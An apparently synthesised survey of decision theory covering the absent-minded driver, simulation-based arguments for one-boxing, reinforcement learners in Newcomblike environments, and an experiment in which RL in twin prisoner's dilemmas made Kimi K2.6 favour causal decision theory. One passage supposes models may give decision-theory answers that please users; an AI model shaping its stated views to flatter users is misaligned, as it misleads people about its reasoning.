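The double counting also explains why the driver values his trip at 8/5 in the causal calculation at an exit, when he valued it at only 4/3 in the bar, even though he was certain then that he would reach an exit. The difference does not affect his choice under CDT, because the values of both acts rise together.

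One could avoid the puzzle by describing the problem differently. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) argues that a proper model never lets an agent face the same choice twice on one path. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may come first. If both follow the same policy, they too drive on with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that one agent could always exit while the other always drives on, which gives an average payoff of 2. The absent-minded driver cannot achieve this. Milano and Perea instead describe a driver who may fail to notice an exit altogether. When he sees one, he learns that he has not missed both, but this never changes which act is better.

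### Why the best policy is stable

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that if an agent cannot tell some of its choice points apart and forms its credences by frequency, as the driver does, then every policy that is best ex ante is also stable when the agent judges each act causally.

To see why, suppose the agent becomes slightly more likely to choose act a. This changes what it does in every situation it cannot tell apart from the present one. For a small enough change, the effects simply add up:

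```
rate of change in ex ante value
  = Σ (expected visits to s) × (gain from choosing a in s)
```

The sum runs over the situations s, and the gain is measured against what the agent would otherwise do. The agent's credence that it is in s is the expected number of visits to s divided by the expected number of visits to all situations. The sum is therefore positive exactly when CDT favours a. For the driver, the policy's value as assessed at the bar changes with p at a rate of 4 − 6p, and CDT's comparison divides this rate by 1 + p, the number of exits he expects to see. CDT cannot favour altering the best policy, because a small step in the favoured direction would then improve it.

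The converse fails because an agent following CDT considers changing only one choice at a time. Suppose an agent must press a left or right button twice and will not remember the first press when it makes the second. Pressing right twice is worth 2, pressing left twice is worth 1, and pressing one of each is worth 0. If the agent expects its other press to be left, it should press left now, since pressing right would reduce the value from 1 to 0. Always pressing left is therefore stable, although always pressing right is better. Pressing right with probability 1/3 is also stable, because each button then has an expected value of 2/3, but no policy has a lower ex ante value. To find the best policy, the agent would have to compare the stable policies ex ante, and an agent that can do this could have chosen its policy by ex ante value from the start.

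### Being the simulation

An agent simulated by a predictor is in a position like the driver's. It chooses once in the simulation and once in front of the real boxes, and it may be unable to tell which choice it is making. Several writers, including Neal, have used this idea to argue that a causal agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem.

If the agent is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000. If it is facing the real boxes, taking one box costs it $1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out the difference for an agent with a credence of 0.5 in each:

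```
one box − both boxes = 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000
                     = 499,500
```

CDT recommends taking one box as long as the agent's credence that it is in the simulation is above about 0.1%. The agent supposes that only one act changes, without knowing whether that act is inside the simulation. It therefore doesn't have to imagine that mathematics is different, as an FDT agent does when it supposes that its function returns something different everywhere at once.

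The same reasoning can lead a causal agent to pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, the predictor runs a simulation in which the agent sees tails and receives the request for $100. An agent that sees tails should then assign equal probability to being the simulation, where paying causes a gain of $10,000, and being the real agent, where paying loses $100. Paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as the policy of paying had before the toss. The agent still takes its observation into account, but seeing tails no longer tells it how the real coin landed.

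The argument depends on what the agent believes and wants. If the agent is certain that no simulation could have its experiences, it will conclude that it is facing the real boxes and take both. The simulated agent must also care about the real agent's winnings. If it cares only about what happens to itself, a full box outside the simulation is worth nothing to it.

How the agent divides its credence also matters. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates the agent and bases that decision on the result. The agent therefore makes one choice if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. In it, a woman wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and cannot remember any earlier waking. "Halfers"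 keep a credence of one half in heads, while "thirders" count the expected wakings and give heads one third.

A halfer facing this predictor has a credence of 1/4 that it is in the simulation, and a thirder has a credence of 1/3. With the usual sums, both take one box. But suppose the opaque box can hold only $2,500. The policy of taking one box is still better, at $1,875 against $1,625. For the thirder, taking one box is ahead by about $167:

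```
thirder: 1/3 × 2,500 − 2/3 × 1,000 =  167
halfer:  1/4 × 2,500 − 3/4 × 1,000 = −125
```

The halfer takes both boxes, so it does not follow the better policy. The stability result relies on thirding, which is how the driver formed his credence of 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein give another reason to worry about halfing. On each waking, a halfer would accept a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. It would make this bet once on heads and twice on tails, so it would lose an average of 45 cents per toss.

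### Imperfect predictors and similar people

Most people who predict what an agent will do do not run exact copies of it. Cooper and colleagues ask how far the approach extends to these people. They describe each predictor or similar person with a dependence function F, which gives the probability of that person's acts for each policy the agent might have.

In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with a drug preventing her from remembering the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does and 0 if only Dorothea does. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

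```
F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³
```

This is exactly what would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That model has six simulations and one real Dorothea, so her credence that she is a simulation is 6/7. Three policies are then stable. Never cooperating is worth about 2.08 to her, cooperating 36% of the time is worth 1.68, and cooperating 88% of the time is worth 2.19. The 88% policy is the best of all her policies, and the 36% policy is the worst.

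Cooper and colleagues prove that a fixed number of simulations can reproduce F exactly if and only if F is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts that can be written without negative coefficients. When F has this form, every ex ante optimal policy is stable. If F involves a square root, for instance, no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. But if F is continuous, models with more and more simulations approximate it, and their best policies approach the true best ones.

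The approach can also protect the agent from some exploitation. In one version of the game where a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, she in effect simulates the buyer four times. If all four simulations buy the same box, she puts $3 in the other one. If all four refuse, she puts $3 in a box at random, and if their choices differ, she leaves both empty. The buyer's best policy is to refuse about 95% of the time, which earns him about a cent on average. A buyer who thinks he may be one of the simulations has no causal reason to depart from that policy.

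The paper's most general method, which uses no simulations, gives the agent some credence in being each predictor or similar person, weighted by how strongly that individual responds to small changes in the agent's policy. It also specifies how the agent's act would alter theirs. If F is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope everywhere, every ex ante optimal policy is stable under these beliefs.

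Many different sets of beliefs satisfy the method's conditions. The predictor that is right 75% of the time, for example, might always simulate the agent and then, one time in four, do the opposite of what the simulation indicates. The agent's credence that it is in the simulation would then be one half instead of one third, but its act there would have only half as much influence on average. CDT recommends the same choice on both models. So unless the agent knows how the predictor works, it can't use the method to determine how likely it is to be in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, which is different from showing that the agent's evidence supports those beliefs.

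### Where self-locating beliefs fall short

The method can fail when a small change in the agent's policy causes a large change in a predictor's response. For example, a predictor might leave the box empty if it detects any randomising, however slight. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some such problems, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy stable. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. They also show that the method can fail if two people's random choices are correlated even after their policies are fixed.

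The problem is harder when the predictor contains nothing that resembles the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, even if the predictor does not simulate it. But this may require the agent to disregard what it can see. If two prisoners reason alike but wear different coloured shoes, each can tell which one it is by looking down. A prisoner that follows causal decision theory will confess if it accepts this evidence, and will stay silent only if it gives some credence to being the prisoner in the other shoes.

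The predictor could also base its forecast on the agent's genes. Cooper and colleagues count one-boxing as the best policy here because they judge a policy by what it is evidence for. A CDT agent choosing a policy at any time after its birth would still take both boxes, since it cannot affect its genes. Self-locating beliefs can make one-boxing stable only if the agent gives some credence to being the process that settles the prediction, but nothing in that process deliberates about boxes.

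Nozick's would-be scholar could reason the same way. If he thinks his choice of career is evidence about which man was his father, he could give some credence to being whatever determined that, and so choose baseball. A causal decision theorist who rejects this reasoning can restrict self-locating beliefs to beings that might actually be having the agent's thoughts. The agent would then take one box when the predictor simulates it and both boxes when the predictor reads its genes, even if the two predictors were equally accurate.

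## What people, learning algorithms and language models can carry out

The absent-minded driver knows that he makes exactly one choice at each exit, but ordinary life is not clearly divided into choices in this way. To follow CDT from day to day, an agent has to divide its time into choices, predict its later choices, and form credences about its present act that do not destabilize the choice it is making. Deliberating also takes time, so the agent needs to know how much of its conduct a single decision covers before it compares its options.

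### How much one decision covers

A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before an important job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no offer. Professor Procrastinate can write the review, but if she agreed she would keep putting it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith.

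Suppose these outcomes have utilities of 10, 6 and 0, and let q be the professor's credence that she would write the review after agreeing.

| What she is choosing | Scores | Verdict if q is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Her reply | Agree: 10q. Decline: 6 | Decline |
| Her reply and what she does afterwards | Agree and review: 10. Decline: 6. Agree and do nothing: 0 | Agree and review |

If she is choosing only her reply, she should decline unless q is above 0.6. If she is choosing the reply and the review together, q does not matter.

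Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about what she is obliged to do. "Actualists" say she should decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed. "Possibilists" say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts available to her over her whole life. Applying CDT to her reply alone gives the actualist answer. The moral dispute usually assumes that there is a fact about what she would do later, whereas an agent following CDT needs only a credence about what she would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution to the moral dispute for a future that is still open.

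Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who made the case well known in 1986, noticed that actualism seems to give the professor two incompatible obligations: to say no, and to say yes and then write. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that she ought to say no only because she would not write after saying yes. If she did say yes and write, that reason would no longer hold, and she would have done everything she ought. According to *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they also distinguished evaluating options from selecting the right set of options, which they thought depends on the question being asked. This may make the two verdicts consistent, but the professor still has to answer the student today, and she expects not to write.

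The philosopher Brian Hedden proposes that an agent's options are the decisions it is able to make now. A decision can cover as much of the agent's future as the agent can settle now. The professor can therefore consider deciding to agree and write the review, but she has to allow for the chance that she won't carry the decision out. If the student needs the review this afternoon, she might be 90% confident of carrying it out, so the decision scores 9 and she should make it. If the review is due in a month and her confidence is 10%, the decision scores 1 and she should decline. On some accounts of intention, she cannot make the second decision if she is sure it will fail.

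Hedden argues that a theory of rational choice should give guidance that the agent is in a position to follow. A hiker might be able to wade across a fast river but seriously doubt that she can. If her options included everything she could do, she might be required to cross without being able to know that she was. Hedden therefore requires that an agent be able to carry out its options, and that agents with the same mental states have the same options.

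*Options must be external* (2020) argues that these requirements leave nobody with any options. For any decision, we can imagine a Frankfurt case in which a bystander would stop someone from making it. That person lacks the option, so anyone else in the same mental state must lack it too. The paper concludes that an agent's options depend partly on the world outside its mind. Hedden answers that someone under a bystander's control is not subject to the demands of rationality. *What Are Our Options?* proposes instead that an option may be an action or a set of actions, provided the agent can secure it at the time.

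The choice of unit also matters in cases where the acts CDT recommends conflict with the plan it recommends. Schwarz's defence of CDT in Newcomb Insurance relied on the agent lacking control over its later bet, but how much control people have over what they will do a minute later is partly a psychological question. Two people with the same credences and desires could therefore get different advice from CDT because one is better at sticking to decisions.

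The unit of choice also has a minimum length. An agent that needs a minute to compare its options cannot make a new choice every second, so for most of that minute it must act on an earlier decision or on habit.

### The work of looking ahead

Forecasting one's own choices takes much more effort as the number of choices grows. The walker with the umbrella had two choice points and eight policies. With five choices, two acts available each time and one of two observations between them, she would have more than two billion policies. Working backwards is much easier because she needs only one comparison at each fork. But there are 341 forks with five choices and 349,525 with ten, and nobody could compare acts at every fork for a week of hourly decisions.

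One alternative is to learn from experience how well each act tends to turn out. Many programs do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different acts, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the acts that have done well. The designer divides time into steps, so the program does not have to. In the common method called Q-learning, the program stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will receive from now on if it performs act a in situation s. After each step it updates the estimate:

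```
new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]
```

Here r is the reward the algorithm has just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets how quickly the algorithm learns, and γ is the weight given to later rewards. The last term estimates those later rewards on the assumption that the algorithm will next choose whichever act a′ has the highest estimate. This lets it take later choices into account without building a decision tree.

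### Learners that others can predict

This method works well if the environment responds only to what the program does. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied environments that also respond to the program's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. Their main example is a driverless car. Suppose a test car drives cautiously or aggressively at random each day, and other drivers do not know which to expect. The test might show that caution prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But if such cars became common and were always cautious, other drivers would learn to cut in front of them, which would make journeys much longer and remove some of the safety benefit.

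In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the learner takes one box, but not how its random draw will come out on this occasion. The average rewards are

```
taking one box    = 10p
taking both boxes = 10p + 5
following the policy = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5)
                     = 5 + 5p
```

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns a reward of 10. But whatever the learner's current policy, taking both boxes earns it 5 more than taking one. It therefore takes both boxes more often, which lowers p and the rewards for both acts. If it settles on a policy, it will be to take both boxes, for a reward of 5.

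Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their theorem covers learners that, as time goes on, almost always choose the act with the highest estimated value, and whose estimates become accurate for any policy they settle on. Any such policy must be ratifiable in every situation that the learner keeps encountering. If it included an act that was worse than another, the better act would eventually have the higher estimate, and the learner would switch to it. Q-learning and two similar methods meet the condition on accuracy if they keep trying every act, learn at suitable rates, and face an environment in which small changes in policy have small effects. One-boxing is the best policy in Newcomb's problem, but these learners cannot settle on it because it is not ratifiable.

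The learner behaves like a CDT agent here without using a causal diagram. It estimates each act's value by averaging what followed that act, which is the kind of evidence EDT uses. But the predictor knows only the policy, so given the policy, the act carries no further information about what is in the box. If the predictor could foresee each act with some fixed accuracy, one-boxing would have the higher average reward, and the same algorithm would learn to take one box. Whether the learner behaves like CDT or EDT depends on what the predictor can detect.

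The outcome also depends on whether the learner keeps experimenting. A learner that stops trying the alternatives may never discover that another act would bring more, so it can go on taking one box indefinitely. Bell and colleagues show that any policy of always choosing the same act can persist this way.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, with a reward of 10 for survival, the only ratifiable policy is to visit each city half the time. This is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5. A common kind of learner chooses the act with the highest estimated reward, except in random experiments that become rarer over time. At any given time it favours one city, so it can never split its choices evenly. Death anticipates that city, the learner's estimate for it falls, and the learner switches to the other. As the experiments become rarer, the learner's average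 reward approaches zero.

A learner can do better if it gives higher probabilities to acts with higher estimates and slowly becomes less random. Bell and colleagues tested this method in a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still brings a reward of 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two times in three. The learners reliably found it if their randomness fell slowly enough.

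However, slow learning is not always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each equally often. A learner that comes close to this policy tends to drift away again, and they prove that it almost certainly never settles. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the learner's own probabilities, with a loss ten times as bad as a win is good. The learners kept changing their favourite move, and those that mostly played their favourite stayed with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that no stable pattern ever emerges, but have not proved it.

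When several policies are ratifiable, a learner may also settle on a poor one, as the forgetful agent with two buttons could. Suppose two copies of a learner get a larger reward if both choose A than if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If the learner mostly chooses B, choosing A will rarely bring a reward, so it may keep choosing B.

The difficulty comes from assigning values to acts. According to earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite, a learner that assigns values to whole policies will settle on the one with the highest average reward. This is easy when there are only a few policies to try, but it is much less clear how to do it for a car that must respond to the many situations it meets on the road. Bell and colleagues also point out that most real environments respond mainly to acts, so value-based learning may still be a good starting point.

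### Training a language model against copies of itself

Bell and colleagues left open whether their results extend to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of acts directly instead of deriving them from estimates. Developers use such methods to train language models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that applied one to Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6.

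The experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each telling the model that it was playing a single game with another instance of itself that had received the same prompt. In one, two stallholders had to hold their prices or slash them. In another, each instance wrote a haiku, and its payoff depended on whether the two poems mentioned a river. No prompt mentioned decision theory or used the word "cooperate", but every game was a prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest ones, the model received these payoffs:

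| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The model cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| The model defects | 2 | 0 |

At each training step, the model produced 16 responses to each prompt. The experimenters gave each response the average payoff its choice would earn against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far it scored above or below the group's average. If k of the 16 responses cooperate, then

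```
total for a defector   = 2k
total for a cooperator = (k − 1) − (16 − k) = 2k − 17
```

A defecting response therefore scores 17/15, or about 1.13, points more per opponent than a cooperating one, whatever the others do. Yet the responses average 1 point if all 16 cooperate and 0 if they all defect. The training stops favouring either choice only when every response is the same.

After 70 training steps, the model had learned to defect. In the published examples from the pricing game, it held its price at the first step, reasoning that its copy would reach the same conclusion. At the last step, it cut its price because that earned more whatever the other stallholder did.

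Some readers objected that a training method which lowers the average reward must be faulty. Others replied that the method improves performance against a fixed opponent, and that the trained model would do better than the untrained one against any such opponent. One commenter applied the point to Newcomb's problem. Let p be the model's probability of taking one box, and let x be 1 if it takes one box on this occasion and 0 if it takes both. Suppose the reward is 10p − x. The average reward is then 9p, so a higher p is better. But all the responses in a group come from the same model, so they share the same p, and those that take one box receive 1 less than those that take both. The training therefore reduces p. This informal argument suggests that the result of Bell and colleagues also applies to policy-gradient methods, at least in simple cases.

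Training would instead favour cooperation if each response received the total payoff of both players, because two cooperators would earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector. Commenters expected developers to train teams of agents in roughly this way. One commenter thought this would also make models less sympathetic to CDT, though the experiment did not test that.

### What the trained model said about decision theory

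The experimenters expected the defection and were more interested in whether it would change the model's opinions. They asked Kimi K2.6 for its favourite decision theory 1,000 times. It was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before the training, a difference far too large to be chance. The non-causal theories it favoured were mostly functional and updateless decision theory, not EDT.

They also used the Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench), a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories. The other 130 are about the model's attitudes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both kinds. One is about what to choose in a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, and another is about whether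 someone about to face Newcomb's transparent boxes should wear a sleep mask.

On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed in the other direction. The net change was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors or several parties, and 3 concerned abstract questions, so the change extended beyond the games used in training. Kimi answered yes to whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in none of 20 trials before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

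The change does not seem to come from a loss of ability. After training, the model still correctly answered almost 90% of the questions that had a right answer, and the slight decline was hard to distinguish from chance. But the experimenters compared the trained model with the same model before training, so their results cannot show which feature of the training mattered. A copy trained on the same prompts but rewarded for cooperating would be a more informative comparison. If its sympathy for CDT fell, the rewards for defecting would be the likely cause of the original change. If its sympathy rose, merely thinking about these games might be enough to raise it.

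The wording of a question also made a large difference. When the question mentioned that most users of the forum LessWrong take one box, the model's answers favoured CDT over EDT in 12% of trials before training and 25% afterwards. The experimenters stress that they designed their games to make the effect easy to detect, and they do not know how large it would be in the training of commercial models.

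### Stated views and choices over many steps

So far, more capable models have tended to say that they reject CDT. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a blog post from early 2026, cites a December 2024 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, which found that models with better general abilities were more likely to choose one box. It also cites informal tests from June 2025 in which every model chose one box. When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory is correct, each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. These models know what the theories imply. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's factual questions correctly.

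This trend is surprising if training rewards the choices that CDT recommends. One of DTBench's developers suggested that companies have not yet done much training of the relevant kind. Another commenter doubted that the answers reveal the models' own preferences. People who ask about functional decision theory usually like it, and a model may have learned to give the answers they favor. Gardner's readers also only reported what they would do, but they were not trying to please a user.

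A model's choices in a single game do not reveal its theory either. Suppose it is unsure how often it cooperates, and regards every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If it cooperates, that is evidence of a high rate, so its credence that its copy cooperates rises to two thirds. If it defects, the credence falls to one third. With the payoffs in the table above, EDT gives

```
V(cooperate) = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3
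V(defect)    = 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0    = 2/3
```

Both EDT and CDT recommend defecting. EDT would also recommend defecting if the model knew exactly how often it cooperates, because it would then learn nothing new about the copy from its own choice. But EDT recommends cooperating if the model is sure that it either always cooperates or always defects and doesn't know which. The experimenters doubt that a model can find out by introspection how often it cooperates, just as people cannot say how often they would choose paper in rock-paper-scissors.

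It is even harder to tell whether a model follows CDT from one choice to the next. All of Kimi's training games ended after one simultaneous choice. A model writes its response one word or part of a word at a time, but the experimenters scored each response as a whole. The training therefore favoured responses that ended in defection, but did not make each word the causally best choice at that moment. A model's preference for CDT in a questionnaire also does not show that it can forecast its later choices or that it will carry out a plan.

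An experimenter could run a more direct test using the seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. On Monday, the experimenter would let the model pay 20 cents to avoid Tuesday's offer. If it declined, the experimenter would make the offer in a later exchange, with the prediction already fixed. An agent that follows CDT on both days, and knows that it will, pays on Monday. If the model declines on Monday and then buys a box on Tuesday, it may be choosing causally on both days without foreseeing on Monday that it will buy. If it declines both offers, it has avoided the loss, however it answers Newcomb's problem.
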